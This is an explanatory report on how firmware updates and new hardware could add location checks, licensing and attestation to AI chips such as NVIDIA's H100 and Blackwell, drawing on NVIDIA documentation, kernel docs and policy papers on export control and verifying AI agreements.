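# Adding safeguards to AI chips by firmware update and by hardware replacement

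## What firmware is, and where a safeguard can sit on an AI chip

An AI chip, such as NVIDIA's H100, is a processor for training and running AI models. A safeguard is any function on the chip that reports, verifies or limits how or where someone uses it. Under some proposals, a server at a known location would time the chip's signed replies to work out the farthest it could be from the server. Others would let the chip run only while it has a valid licence. Researchers usually call these functions hardware-enabled mechanisms, and the Chip Security Act has brought the idea to the US Congress.

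Much of the interest in chip safeguards comes from export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but exporters and officials have no reliable way of knowing who holds a chip after export, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from CNAS, a Washington think tank. The paper describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. The other motive is to verify agreements on AI development. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that current rules on large training runs rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that proposed treaties assume technical checks which nobody has yet built to the necessary standard. Millions of chips are already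 in use without safeguards, and safeguards built only into new chips would not cover them. Two questions follow: what a firmware update can add to existing chips, and how fast new chips will replace old ones to provide what an update cannot.

### Hardware, firmware and software

These three differ mostly in who can change them and when. Hardware is the circuitry, which the manufacturer sets at the factory and can improve only in the next design. A small exception is the fuse, a tiny element on the chip that an electric current can permanently burn out.

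Firmware is the low-level code that runs on the chip's own small processors. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and is stored in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. The manufacturer can issue new versions after the chip is sold. On a modern AI chip, only the manufacturer can produce a version that the chip will accept, but the owner decides whether and when to install it. Software here means everything above the firmware: the operating system, the AI programs, and the driver through which the host computer controls the chip. The owner can change most of it at any time without permission.

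An AI server contains a lot of firmware, both on its AI chips and in the parts around them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small control processors on each of its chips, and that one of these has access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. NVIDIA's update guide for the DGX B200, a Blackwell-generation server, lists firmware versions for more than twenty components, including network cards, power supplies and storage drives (NVIDIA, 2025). Some of the components come from other companies, such as Intel and Samsung.

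Most updates fix faults, but they can also add functions. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), a document on small connected devices from the internet's main standards body, lists this among the ordinary purposes of an update. An update cannot add circuits, but the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power use, so new firmware might report or cap these quantities. Ansari considers this weak against a determined owner because engineers designed the counters for debugging.

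### One update, from signature to restart

Suppose that NVIDIA has written new firmware for the H100 that includes a location check. Its engineers first run the finished file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. They then sign the fingerprint with a private key that only the company holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature, and nobody without the private key can forge it. Because security depends on keeping the private key secret, the Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot*, a specification from an industry body for data centre equipment, recommends that the key anchored in the hardware sign only other keys, which then handle routine firmware signing.

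The owner currently has to download the firmware file. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, operators of H100 and H200 servers download the package from a support portal and run the update tool with an administrator's password. Blackwell servers work the same way, and NVIDIA's *Known Issues* page for them notes that the download is not automatic. The small devices Moran has in mind, by contrast, update themselves without involving the user. A server owner who does not want a location check can choose not to download the update that adds it.

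Installing firmware takes the server out of use. In the procedure from NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps*, the operator stops all work on the chips, compares the installed versions with the new ones, writes the firmware and restarts the machine. The two main trays, one with the AI chips and one with the ordinary processors, take about 90 minutes together, and the network cards take another 30. Some components run their new firmware only after a complete loss of power, so the operator also unplugs every power supply for five to six minutes. NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.1* release notes list times for a Blackwell server of about 11 minutes for the tray of AI chips and 35 to 85 minutes for the other tray, depending on whether the operator updates its parts in parallel. These are short interruptions for one machine, and the update tool accepts a list of servers, so a large operator doesn't have to update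 them one by one. Getting owners to install the firmware at all is probably harder.

**Root of trust and secure boot.** When the power returns, the first code to run is the root of trust. The manufacturer wrote it permanently into the chip, so no update can alter it, and fuses hold a hash of the manufacturer's public key. The sequence in the Open Compute Project's specification then goes as follows:

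1. The root of trust copies the first part of the new firmware, and the public key that came with it, into memory inside the chip, where nobody can swap them during the check.
2. It hashes that public key and compares the result with the value in the fuses.
3. If the two match, it uses the key to check the signature on the firmware.
4. Only if the signature is good does the new code run, and that code can then check the next piece.

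This process is called secure boot. If an owner edits the file to remove the location check, the fingerprint changes, the signature no longer matches, and the chip will not start with the edited version. The failure should not ruin the chip, because the specification requires a way to recover. Any firmware the chip loads during recovery must also pass a signature check.

NVIDIA publishes little about how the H100 loads its firmware, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, inferred the process from patents and from the traffic between the driver and the chip. A dedicated security processor starts first. The driver on the host computer then sends it firmware for the chip's main control processor, and the security processor checks NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware before launching it. Because the host supplies some of the H100's firmware at start-up, a new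 driver can include new firmware.

Secure boot is weaker against someone with physical access to the chip, such as a smuggler. An attacker can load altered firmware and disturb the supply voltage during the signature check, so that the check wrongly passes. Petrie and Aarne describe this as the most common physical attack on secure boot. Designers can defend against it by, for example, repeating important steps and comparing the results. NVIDIA has built in countermeasures of some kind since before the H100, but CNAS judges that the firmware protections on its recent chips would probably not hold against an adversary with physical access.

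**Rollback protection.** Signatures on old firmware remain valid, so secure boot alone would let the owner reinstall the NVIDIA-signed version from before the location check. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter made of fuses, which can only go up because a burned fuse can't be restored. If *s* is the version number in the signed file and *h* is the number in the fuses, the chip starts only when *s* ≥ *h*. A chip whose counter is at 7 refuses version 6 but accepts versions 7 and 8. After it accepts version 8, the counter can move up to 8.

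NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* sets out this rule for the company's automotive chips. The counter for the early boot firmware has 32 fuses that can be burned after sale, so it can increase at most 32 times in the field. It can increase there only if the company that builds the product has opted in.

Public documentation is thinner for data centre chips. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that owners of Hopper servers (the H100's generation) who use the company's Secure AI features cannot return from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. But NVIDIA's guide for the B200 has a chapter on forcing a downgrade, so older firmware can evidently still be installed in some cases. Rollback protection also doesn't prevent an owner from never updating, because a chip's counter does not reach 7 until version 7 has run on it.

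**Device key and attestation.** An inspector needs more than the owner's word to confirm that the update was installed. NVIDIA burns a different private key, called the device key, into the fuses of each H100 and uses the matching public key to issue a certificate for that chip. Gu and colleagues conclude, largely from NVIDIA's patents, that only one security processor on the chip can read the device key.

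Attestation is a report that the chip signs with its device key. As the chip starts, it records hashes of the firmware it loads. To check whether a particular H100 is running version 7, the inspector sends it a random number, which prevents the owner from reusing an old answer. The chip signs the number and its hashes and returns them. The inspector checks that the key's certificate leads back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA has not revoked it, and that the hashes match the ones NVIDIA published for version 7. A chip still on version 6 would pass secure boot, because version 6 has a valid signature, but the different hashes in its attestation report would reveal the missing update.

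The report identifies the chip and its firmware, but not the chip's owner or location. An owner can always keep a chip offline and send no report. An inspector who receives no report cannot tell whether the chip was smuggled or is broken.

### Four places for a safeguard

A safeguard can run as software on the host computer, as firmware, on a component that someone adds to the server, or in circuits on the chip itself. Petrie and Aarne compare the four, and their judgements come out roughly like this:

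| Place | Speed of deployment | Resistance to the owner | Possible on chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the host | Fast; outside companies can write it | Low: the owner can run something else | Yes |
| Firmware | Fast once the manufacturer has written and signed it | Moderate: signatures stop edits, physical attacks may still work | Yes, within the limits of the chip's circuits |
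| Added component | Slower: someone must build it and fit it to each server | Moderate: the owner may detach or bypass it unless an enclosure protects it | Yes |
| The chip itself | Years | Highest | No |

Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on host software that uses keys in the server's processors to sign a record of which code and data went into a training run. This record gives an auditor good evidence of what happened on that machine. However, the owner does not have to use the software for every run, so it can support a claim about past work but cannot stop the owner from doing other work.

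Firmware can impose limits because the chip will not start without firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne give the example of firmware that lets the chip keep working only if the manufacturer or a regulator occasionally authorises it. They would combine this with host software, and the regulator would renew the authorisation only after auditors had seen evidence that the owner kept to the rules. The combination would cover both past and future use without new hardware. However, it would depend on the manufacturer to write and sign the code, and outsiders would find it hard to confirm what firmware on a proprietary chip does.

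An added component avoids some of that dependence. It could be a card in a spare slot or a replacement for an existing server part. The network card is a good candidate, since traffic between servers passes through it and operators can already swap it for another maker's, as Amazon does in some of its NVIDIA systems. A plug-in management module would be easier to replace, but it sits off the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings. Either component can be separated from the chip, so Petrie and Aarne would put it and the chip inside an enclosure that shows signs of tampering or disables the chip when someone opens it.

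Circuits on the chip itself offer the best security and the best view of the chip's work, but they take the longest to arrive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to add a change to all leading designs, and that older chips would then stay useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari cites a similar estimate from earlier work, with 18 months to 4 years for development and 4 more years for the chips to spread. These numbers are rough because NVIDIA does not publish its design schedules, and because older chips will matter for longer if purchases of new ones slow down. Even after frontier developers move on from a chip, someone else can keep using it without the safeguard.

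## What the documentation of shipped chips shows, generation by generation

The safeguards that a firmware update can add depend on what the manufacturer built into the chip. A location check, for example, needs firmware that the owner cannot edit and a key the chip can use to sign its reply. NVIDIA added these features over several generations of chips. The best public evidence comes from NVIDIA's own papers and from the documentation of nova-core, an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA chips, which covers how the chips start because driver developers need to know this.

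*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an NVIDIA white paper (Nertney, 2023), describes how the company added security features from Volta to Hopper. The V100, a Volta chip, already authenticated its firmware at start-up. The T4, which came between Volta and Ampere, also encrypted the firmware to make it harder for attackers to read it and look for flaws. Ampere servers added a separate microcontroller that checks whether NVIDIA has revoked the installed firmware. Hopper, the generation of the H100, added attestation and confidential computing (a mode in which the chip encrypts and isolates a customer's work).

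### How Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell chips start

An Ampere chip checks its firmware in several stages, spread over more than one of its small control processors. Two of these processors matter here: the SEC2, which handles security, and the GSP, which runs the chip's main management firmware. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* and *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* pages together give this sequence:

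1. After a reset, a program named FWSEC runs on the GSP. It checks the firmware for other control processors, such as the one that manages power, and loads it onto them.
2. When the driver on the host computer starts, it runs FWSEC again to set aside a region of memory that only the most trusted firmware can access.
3. The driver loads a second program, the Booter, onto the SEC2. Code in the SEC2's permanent memory checks the Booter's signature.
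4. The Booter checks the signature on the GSP's main firmware and starts it.

The FWSEC page uses the GA102 as its example. Data centres use a different Ampere chip, the A100, and some details may differ on that chip.

In Hopper and Blackwell, NVIDIA replaced most of this with a single security processor, the FSP. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the new sequence:

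1. The FSP starts from its permanent memory as soon as the power comes on, and finishes its own secure boot without any help from the host computer.
2. The driver waits until the FSP is ready.
3. The driver sends the FSP one message. It contains the location of a small piece of firmware, the FMC, along with the FMC's hash, a public key, a signature and some start-up settings.
4. The FSP checks the signature and starts the FMC.
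5. The FMC checks the GSP's main firmware and loads it.

This largely confirms what Gu and colleagues inferred about the H100 from patents and driver traffic, but adds the FMC as an extra stage. The new sequence leaves the driver much less to do than on Ampere, where the driver has to extract programs from the card's memory and manage two processors in the right order. It also has no Booter, so fewer programs could contain a flaw that breaks the chain.

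The driver supplies the public key in the same message as the firmware, so an attacker who controls the driver could supply their own key and a matching signature. To prevent this, the FSP must compare the key with something it already trusts. The kernel developers do not describe that step, but the FSP presumably uses a hash in the chip's fuses, as in the Open Compute Project's specification.

Ampere and Hopper chips both reject edited firmware, so NVIDIA could write a usage limit for either and expect the signature check to protect it. They differ more in how an inspector could later check which firmware a chip is running. NVIDIA lists attested start-up, which lets a chip provide evidence of its firmware, among the features that arrived with Hopper. For an Ampere chip, the inspector would probably have to rely on the host computer's report or visit the data centre.

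### Firmware protection and identity on the H100

NVIDIA writes and signs all the firmware that runs on an H100, and the hardware prevents changes to it between loading and the next reset. The evidence for rollback protection is less direct. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) quotes the product brief for one version of the chip, the H100 NVL. The brief lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation, which lets NVIDIA withdraw a signing key, for example after a theft. Petrie infers that the H100 has secure memory that keeps its contents without power, since rollback protection requires storing the minimum firmware version somewhere.

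That inference may be a little too optimistic. The brief assigns all three functions to a "CEC device", which checks the firmware memory before it lets the GPU start. The device sounds like the separate microcontroller in Ampere servers rather than a part of the GPU. If the version counter is on a separate component, someone with physical access might be able to replace or bypass it, and the GPU might not have as much secure memory to spare for a safeguard.

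NVIDIA says only that going back from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 to an older version is "not supported". This doesn't settle the question either, because it could mean that the chip refuses the older version or just that NVIDIA won't help an owner who installs it.

The device key is much better documented. According to Nertney, NVIDIA destroys every copy of the key except the chip's own during manufacturing, so only the chip should be able to sign with it. At each full reset, the chip derives a second key, the attestation key, and uses the device key to sign a certificate for it. The chip then signs attestation reports with the attestation key. NVIDIA runs an online service that checks the reports. A customer with no internet connection can check them locally but may miss a recent revocation.

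If NVIDIA revokes a chip's certificate, NVIDIA's service rejects reports from that chip, which warns people who rely on them. Nertney does not describe any effect on the chip itself.

An update cannot reproduce the factory step on an older chip. Petrie suggests that a chip without an identity number could generate a random one after sale and store it, if it has secure memory. Someone would still need to match each new number to a physical chip, and by then the chips would be with their owners.

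### Confidential computing came after the chip

Confidential computing is the clearest case of NVIDIA shipping hardware first and making it usable later. It is meant to let a customer rent a chip without trusting the company that runs the data centre. The customer's work runs inside a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated within the server, and the server's CPU prevents the operator from reading the virtual machine's memory. Before using the H100, the virtual machine requests an attestation report from it. The virtual machine and the H100 then set up a shared secret key and encrypt everything that passes between them.

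*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) dates the Hopper generation to 2022. NVIDIA says it gave selected customers early access to confidential computing in July 2023. The formal release came in February 2024, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2024), so the wait was between one and two years. Cloud customers waited longer. *General Availability* (Hande, 2024) announced confidential H100 machines on Microsoft's Azure in September 2024.

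Even then, the feature covered only one chip per virtual machine, which ruled out large training runs. According to the date on its *Confidential Compute* page, NVIDIA fixed this in April 2025 with a mode called Protected PCIe, which combines eight H100 or H200 chips. NVIDIA announced that owners needed a new driver and firmware version 1.7.0 or later. The mode leaves traffic between the chips unencrypted because encrypting it would slow them down.

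NVIDIA therefore twice extended what customers could do with chips they already had. It had to write new secure firmware, change the driver and build the attestation service. An offline licence or location check would need similar parts. But the H100 had encryption engines and a hardware firewall in its silicon from the beginning, and the update put them to use. NVIDIA describes the H100 as the first GPU with confidential computing, and has not brought the feature to Ampere.

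The feature also requires a CPU that can protect a virtual machine, such as recent models from Intel and AMD. Some H100s are in servers that cannot support the feature, so their owners could not turn it on even if a government required them to.

The first H100 release disables the chip's performance counters while confidential computing is fully on, because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is doing. New firmware that reported usage from those counters would have to re-enable them in some restricted way. The driver also blocks work in this mode until someone sets a "ready" flag, normally after a successful attestation. A licence would need roughly the same behaviour, but without letting users set the flag by hand, as they can here.

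### Settings that change a chip without new firmware

Confidential computing is off by default, and turning it on requires no update once the right firmware is installed. It is one of several stored settings on Hopper and Blackwell chips that the Linux kernel documentation calls "knobs". Others control error correction in memory, the links between chips, and whether several virtual machines can share a chip.

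Each knob has two values. The active value applies until the next restart. The persistent value is stored in a small memory that survives a loss of power, and it takes effect at later restarts. To turn on confidential computing, the host changes the persistent value and resets the chip. The FSP handles requests to read or change knobs, so these requests work before the chip has loaded its main firmware.

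A manufacturer could add a safeguard the same way, by shipping the code on every chip with the knob off and turning the knob on later for chips in certain countries or under certain contracts. This would be faster than releasing new firmware, but the firmware would already have to contain the safeguard and define its knob.

NVIDIA built confidential computing for owners who want it, and the host can turn it off as easily as on. For a safeguard that an owner might not want, the FSP would have to accept only changes signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. The kernel documentation does not specify who may change which knob, so it is unclear whether the FSP can already enforce such a rule. Attestation would help to some extent, because a chip in the developer version of confidential computing, which has weaker protection, fails the check.

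### Blackwell and Rubin

Blackwell chips date from 2024 and start up the same way as Hopper chips. TechInformed, summarising a Reuters report on NVIDIA's location software, writes that Blackwell has stronger attestation and security controls than Hopper and Ampere. It cites no company document and gives no technical detail for this, so it is hard to know what an inspector could learn from a Blackwell chip that they could not learn from an H100.

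The improvement in encryption is clearer. Blackwell has dedicated circuits for encrypting the links between chips at close to full speed, according to a reply in an NVIDIA developer forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Here too, the hardware came before the software that enabled it. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list confidential computing on the B200 as generally available in August 2025, but for only one chip per virtual machine. Later in the forum thread, a user who could not get the encrypted links to work was told that support would come in a future release, and then confirmed that eight B200s worked with a newer driver. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for confidential containers now also list the B300, a later Blackwell chip, as supported.

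The next generation is Rubin. NVIDIA describes its main system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs, as in full production. Confidential computing covers one chip or a group of eight on earlier generations, and NVIDIA extends it to the whole rack on Rubin. The links among the AI chips are encrypted, as are those between the AI chips and the CPUs. Rubin's attestation covers the CPUs, AI chips, network cards, firmware, drivers and the running program.

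That wider coverage could help verify an agreement on AI training, because a large run is spread across many chips and the traffic between them passes through the network cards. A report from a single H100 covers only a small part of such a run. But the rack's proof of its state goes to the customer who uses it, so an outside inspector would still need the customer or operator to pass the report on.

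The table lists the features of each chip generation. A blank means that the documents discussed here do not establish whether the chip has the feature.

| Feature | Volta | Ampere | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware check at start-up | Yes | Yes, in several stages | Yes, through the FSP | Yes, through the FSP | |
| Revocation of firmware or signing keys | | Yes | Yes | | |
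| Rollback protection | | | Yes, on the H100 NVL | | |
| Device key in fuses | | | Yes | | |
| Attestation | | Not before Hopper | Yes | Yes, reportedly stronger | Yes, for the whole rack |
| Confidential computing | No | No | Yes, from 2023–24 | Yes, from 2025 | Yes |
| Encrypted links between AI chips | | | Not in the eight-chip mode | Yes, with a later driver | Yes |
| Knobs | | | Yes | Yes | |

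Some of the blanks are probably features that the chips have but the published documentation omits. Blackwell chips, for instance, probably have some kind of device key, since it would be strange if they could produce attestation reports without one.

### Other makers' chips

NVIDIA's documents do not show what other companies have built into their AI chips. They describe AMD as a maker of CPUs that can protect a virtual machine, which is separate from the security of AMD's own AI chips. Google has a security chip, Titan, in the cloud servers that run NVIDIA GPUs for Apple, but that does not show what is inside Google's TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself. No one can infer from an H100 what Huawei or another Chinese maker put in its chips.

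Petrie describes firmware checks, rollback protection and secure memory as relatively common hardware features, so other makers' chips may well have them. Anyone planning an industry-wide update would have to confirm this for each design. If a chip has no signature check, its owner can remove a firmware safeguard by loading different firmware, and no later update can fix that securely.

### Why features tend to persist

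NVIDIA has mostly added to its security features from one generation to the next, partly because engineers reuse designs. The Linux kernel documentation describes one start-up sequence for both Hopper and Blackwell, with the same security processor (the FSP) and the same message format. If NVIDIA removed the FSP, it would have to find another way to start the chip and rewrite the firmware and drivers that depend on the FSP.

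The other reason is customers such as Apple, which uses NVIDIA's confidential computing in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The service now runs partly on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies, and keeps a cryptographically verifiable record of the fleet's hardware.

  

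Apple can add entries to that record but cannot alter old ones without detection. NVIDIA identifies the GPUs as Blackwell chips. If a later generation lacked attestation, Apple would have to redesign the service's security before moving the service to it. NVIDIA also names Dell and SpaceXAI among the companies that use the feature to protect models on customers' premises.

This reasoning works less well for safeguards that restrict the owner. Apple wants attestation because it protects Apple's users from the data centre operator. Few customers would ask NVIDIA to keep a usage licence in its next design, so a law or an export condition would probably have to replace customer demand.

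The closest thing to a dropped feature is Protected PCIe, the eight-chip mode for the H100 and H200, which NVIDIA's 2025 release notes restrict to the Hopper generation. Blackwell replaces it with a multi-chip mode that has encrypted links and protects customers better. Outside tools written for Protected PCIe would still need changes to work with the new mode, and an inspector's software could also need changes when a new generation arrives.

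A chip can also ship before one of its features is ready. Key rotation, which replaces encryption keys before heavy use weakens them, was absent from the first full H100 release. By August 2025, NVIDIA's notes implied that some Hopper modes had it but the B200 did not yet. A rule requiring a safeguard on all new chips would need to specify that the safeguard must work on the day of sale, because a chip may ship with the necessary circuits a year or more before they can be used.

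### What the documents leave open

The amount of unused fuse space is one of the more important unknowns. An offline licence needs somewhere to record that the owner has used it, and fuses could hold that record. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits might be free. NVIDIA has published a figure for the rollback counter on its automotive chips, but not for the unused fuse space on the H100. If only a few dozen bits were free, a regulator would have to issue large licences at long intervals, or have the chip request fresh permission each time it starts.

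It is also uncertain whether these protections would hold against a determined owner. According to Nertney, H100 confidential computing should withstand basic physical attacks, such as a device that records traffic between the chip and the server, but sophisticated physical attacks are explicitly out of scope. The H100's main memory sits in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA considers this memory safe from everyday attack tools and so does not encrypt it, but a state-backed smuggler could have better tools.

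The mode was also designed against a different adversary. It protects a customer's data from the operator of the server, whereas a location check or licence has to work against an operator who may own the chip and be its only user. Nertney also puts denial of service out of scope, including cases where the operator cuts off the network or the power. That inconveniences a customer, but it could also let an operator hide a smuggled chip from an inspector.

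Finally, a manufacturer's paper can describe features that its product does not yet have. In July 2023 Nertney wrote that NVIDIA's software rotated encryption keys automatically and that every H100 would support several chips in one virtual machine. The February 2024 release had neither feature. Nertney had warned that early versions might not support everything in the paper, and NVIDIA later delivered the multi-chip mode. But a regulator relying on the paper would have expected both features well before owners could use them, and only a test on actual chips would have shown that they were missing.

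## Designs for safeguards that an update could deliver

Export controls normally take effect at the point of sale, so a government that tightens its rules cannot apply them to chips already exported. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) raised the possibility of delivering new rules to chips by software update and enforcing them with secure hardware. In its example architecture, every high-performance data centre chip has a hardened security module. The module checks that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date and, where the rules require one, that the chip holds a current operating licence. If a check fails, the module blocks the chip from running. Owners would therefore have to install security fixes, whereas the owner of an H100 can put them off indefinitely.

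CNAS found many of the necessary features on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA, where they serve other purposes, such as keeping unauthorised apps off iPhones. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to close the gaps. Most of that work would go into physical security, because companies do not usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

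CNAS therefore proposed a staged approach. In the short term, firmware updates could add a simple operating licence to exported chips, as an extra precaution for sales already planned to places where diversion is likely. Later chips would show evidence of tampering, making them suitable for places that inspectors can visit. The generations after that would resist tampering well enough to make inspections less necessary. Only the first stage needs no new hardware, and Petrie developed it into a specific design later in 2024.

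### How offline licensing would work

Under offline licensing, an AI chip works only while it has an unused licence from a regulator. The licence is a small file that someone can carry to the chip on a drive, so the chip never has to connect to the internet. Petrie's version contains the ID of the chip it is for, the number of clock cycles it allows, and a licence ID that increases with each new licence.

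The regulator signs the file with its private key. The firmware contains the matching public key, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware prevents an owner from substituting a different key. Governments that did not want one regulator to decide alone could require several signatures, for example from two-thirds of an approved group.

After secure boot, the chip would go through these steps:

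1. The firmware looks in the chip's non-volatile memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence ID is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message asking for one and refuses to do any computation.
4. If a licence passes, the firmware records its ID as used and adds the allowance to a usage meter. The owner can then use the chip normally.
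5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

The chip could store several licences at once, so that a legitimate owner's work would not stop each time one ran out.

A licence for *N* clock cycles lasts *N*/*f* seconds on a chip that runs at *f* cycles per second. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days, at an assumed speed of 1.7 GHz.

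Petrie chose to meter clock cycles because the goal is only to turn chips on or off. Every AI chip can count them, and they correspond closely to time, which makes rules based on them easier to write. A chip probably also has several clocks, which firmware could compare to detect tampering. But a cycle count reveals almost nothing about the work a chip is doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other quantities that a chip could meter, including arithmetic operations, memory traffic, energy and traffic between chips. A regulator that wanted to limit large training runs but not smaller jobs might meter traffic between chips, because large runs depend on it. Petrie would leave finer controls like this to a later update.

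The chip could also slow down, rather than stop completely, when its licence runs out. Ansari describes a version from RAND, a US research organisation, in which performance falls to 1 per cent. Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of their chips, shows that licence checks can work in ordinary products. It is weaker evidence that such checks are secure, since a customer who gets around Intel's check gains only a function they could have bought.

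### Recording which licences a chip has used

If the owner could erase the record of used licences, they could reuse one licence forever. Ordinary flash memory is too easy to rewrite, so Petrie suggests recording each new licence by burning one spare fuse.

If a chip has *B* spare fuses and a working life of *L* days, each licence must therefore last at least *L*/*B* days. With 100 fuses and a life of five years (1,826 days), the minimum is about 18 days. Petrie's 6.8-day example would be too short, since 100 such licences would run out in less than two years. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of fuses, again at 1.7 GHz.

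| Spare fuses | Minimum length of each licence over five years | Clock cycles per licence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91 days | 1.3 × 10^16 |
| 50 | 37 days | 5.4 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.7 × 10^15 |
| 300 | 6 days | 8.9 × 10^14 |

Petrie's guess of tens or hundreds of free fuses spans the full range in the table. Licence length matters because a stolen chip keeps working until its licence runs out. If a regulator stopped issuing licences in an emergency, the last chips might take anywhere from a few days to three months to halt.

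Restarts make the problem worse because, in Petrie's design, a chip that powers off loses the rest of its current licence and uses up another fuse when it starts again. A chip that powered off once a week would use 100 fuses in 100 weeks, even if each licence was meant to last longer than a week. Saving the unused part of a licence would require memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner cannot.

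Petrie also offers an alternative that needs no record of past licences. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request that includes a random number. The owner sends the request to the regulator, which signs and returns it. The chip then runs for a set number of operations before it needs a new authorisation. An old authorisation will not work because it contains a different random number.

This method would also prevent owners from stockpiling licences, because nobody can sign a number that the chip has not yet generated. Under the ordinary design, an owner could save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator demand proof that the owner has used the old licences before it issues more.

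The drawback is that a chip needs the regulator's authorisation every time it starts. After a power cut, a data centre with 100,000 chips would send 100,000 requests at about the same time. The regulator could approve known chips automatically, but a fault in its signing service would leave them idle. For a site with no internet connection, someone would have to carry the requests out and the authorisations back in.

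### Locking out the old firmware

Suppose NVIDIA introduces licensing in version 8 of its firmware. If the chip's rollback counter is still at 7, an owner could install version 8, show it to an inspector and return to version 7 the next day. To prevent this, someone has to raise the counter to 8. Petrie proposes that owners do this when they first install the new firmware, and that the manufacturer do it at the factory for chips not yet sold.

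The regulator can confirm the change through attestation only if the report includes the counter's value. Hashes of the running firmware are not enough, because they would be the same whether the counter was at 7 or 8. Petrie is not sure whether existing reports include the counter and suggests adding a field for it if they do not. Since the counter can never go down, one genuine report showing 8 is lasting proof that the chip cannot return to version 7. A report of the firmware version alone would be out of date as soon as the chip restarted.

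The same problem recurs whenever someone finds a flaw in the licensing firmware. If version 8 has a flaw and version 9 fixes it, a chip whose counter is still at 8 can keep running the flawed version indefinitely. Petrie therefore recommends testing every release thoroughly before it ships and rewarding researchers who report flaws privately. Frequent fixes could also leave fewer fuses for recording licences, because each increase in the counter uses some up.

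None of this affects an owner who never installs version 8. Petrie suggests that governments compel the update if they can, or otherwise make it a condition of favourable treatment for future chip purchases. The manufacturer could also make it a condition of the warranty. These measures would work best on companies that expect to buy more chips, and would do little about a chip that a smuggler already has.

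### What the design needs and how long it would take

Petrie's design depends on three hardware features:

- firmware verification, so that the owner cannot remove the licence check;
- rollback protection, so that the owner cannot return to firmware from before the check;
- non-volatile memory that an attacker would find difficult to modify, for the chip's ID and the record of used licences.

Petrie concludes from NVIDIA's product brief that the H100 has all three, though perhaps with little free memory. A chip with no room to record licences can instead require fresh authorisation each time it starts. Attestation, duplicate meters and tamper-evident packaging would strengthen the system, but Petrie rates them as less important.

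Petrie roughly estimates that a manufacturer could build a working prototype in 3 months and a more robust version in 6, and could deploy the firmware to both new and already sold chips within 12 months. A more secure hardware version would take 2 to 4 years. Both versions could use identical licences, so the regulator could set up its approval process for the firmware version and keep it when the new hardware arrived. Petrie expects the firmware to be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limiter that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because the firmware does not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

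Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less optimistic. They estimate that firmware licences on current chips would take 1 to 3 years and rate the feasibility as medium. CNAS expected on-chip mechanisms in general to take months at best, and more likely years. All these estimates come from people without access to the chips' internal designs, as Petrie acknowledges.

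Progress since then has been slow. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still lists firmware licensing among proposals, and cites surveys that found enforcement mechanisms are still largely policy ideas. This does not prove that the firmware is hard to write, because only the manufacturer can sign it, and the 12 months would begin only when a company such as NVIDIA decided to do the work.

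### How well the protections would hold

The most direct challenge to Petrie's design concerns rollback protection. Scher and Thiergart agree that the H100 appears to have it, but they judge the current implementation "likely not sufficiently secure" and think new chips could be necessary. If they are right, an owner could bypass the design by reinstalling firmware from before the licence check was added. They also consider firmware licences on current chips very unlikely to be secure against states.

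Scher and Thiergart do not report a test of the H100 or describe a particular weakness. Their judgement rests partly on the assumption that the opponent is a government with large resources that wants to break a treaty in secret. Petrie sets a lower standard, so both could be right about the same chip. Petrie's design is intended to make physical attacks too expensive or unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips, even if some succeed.

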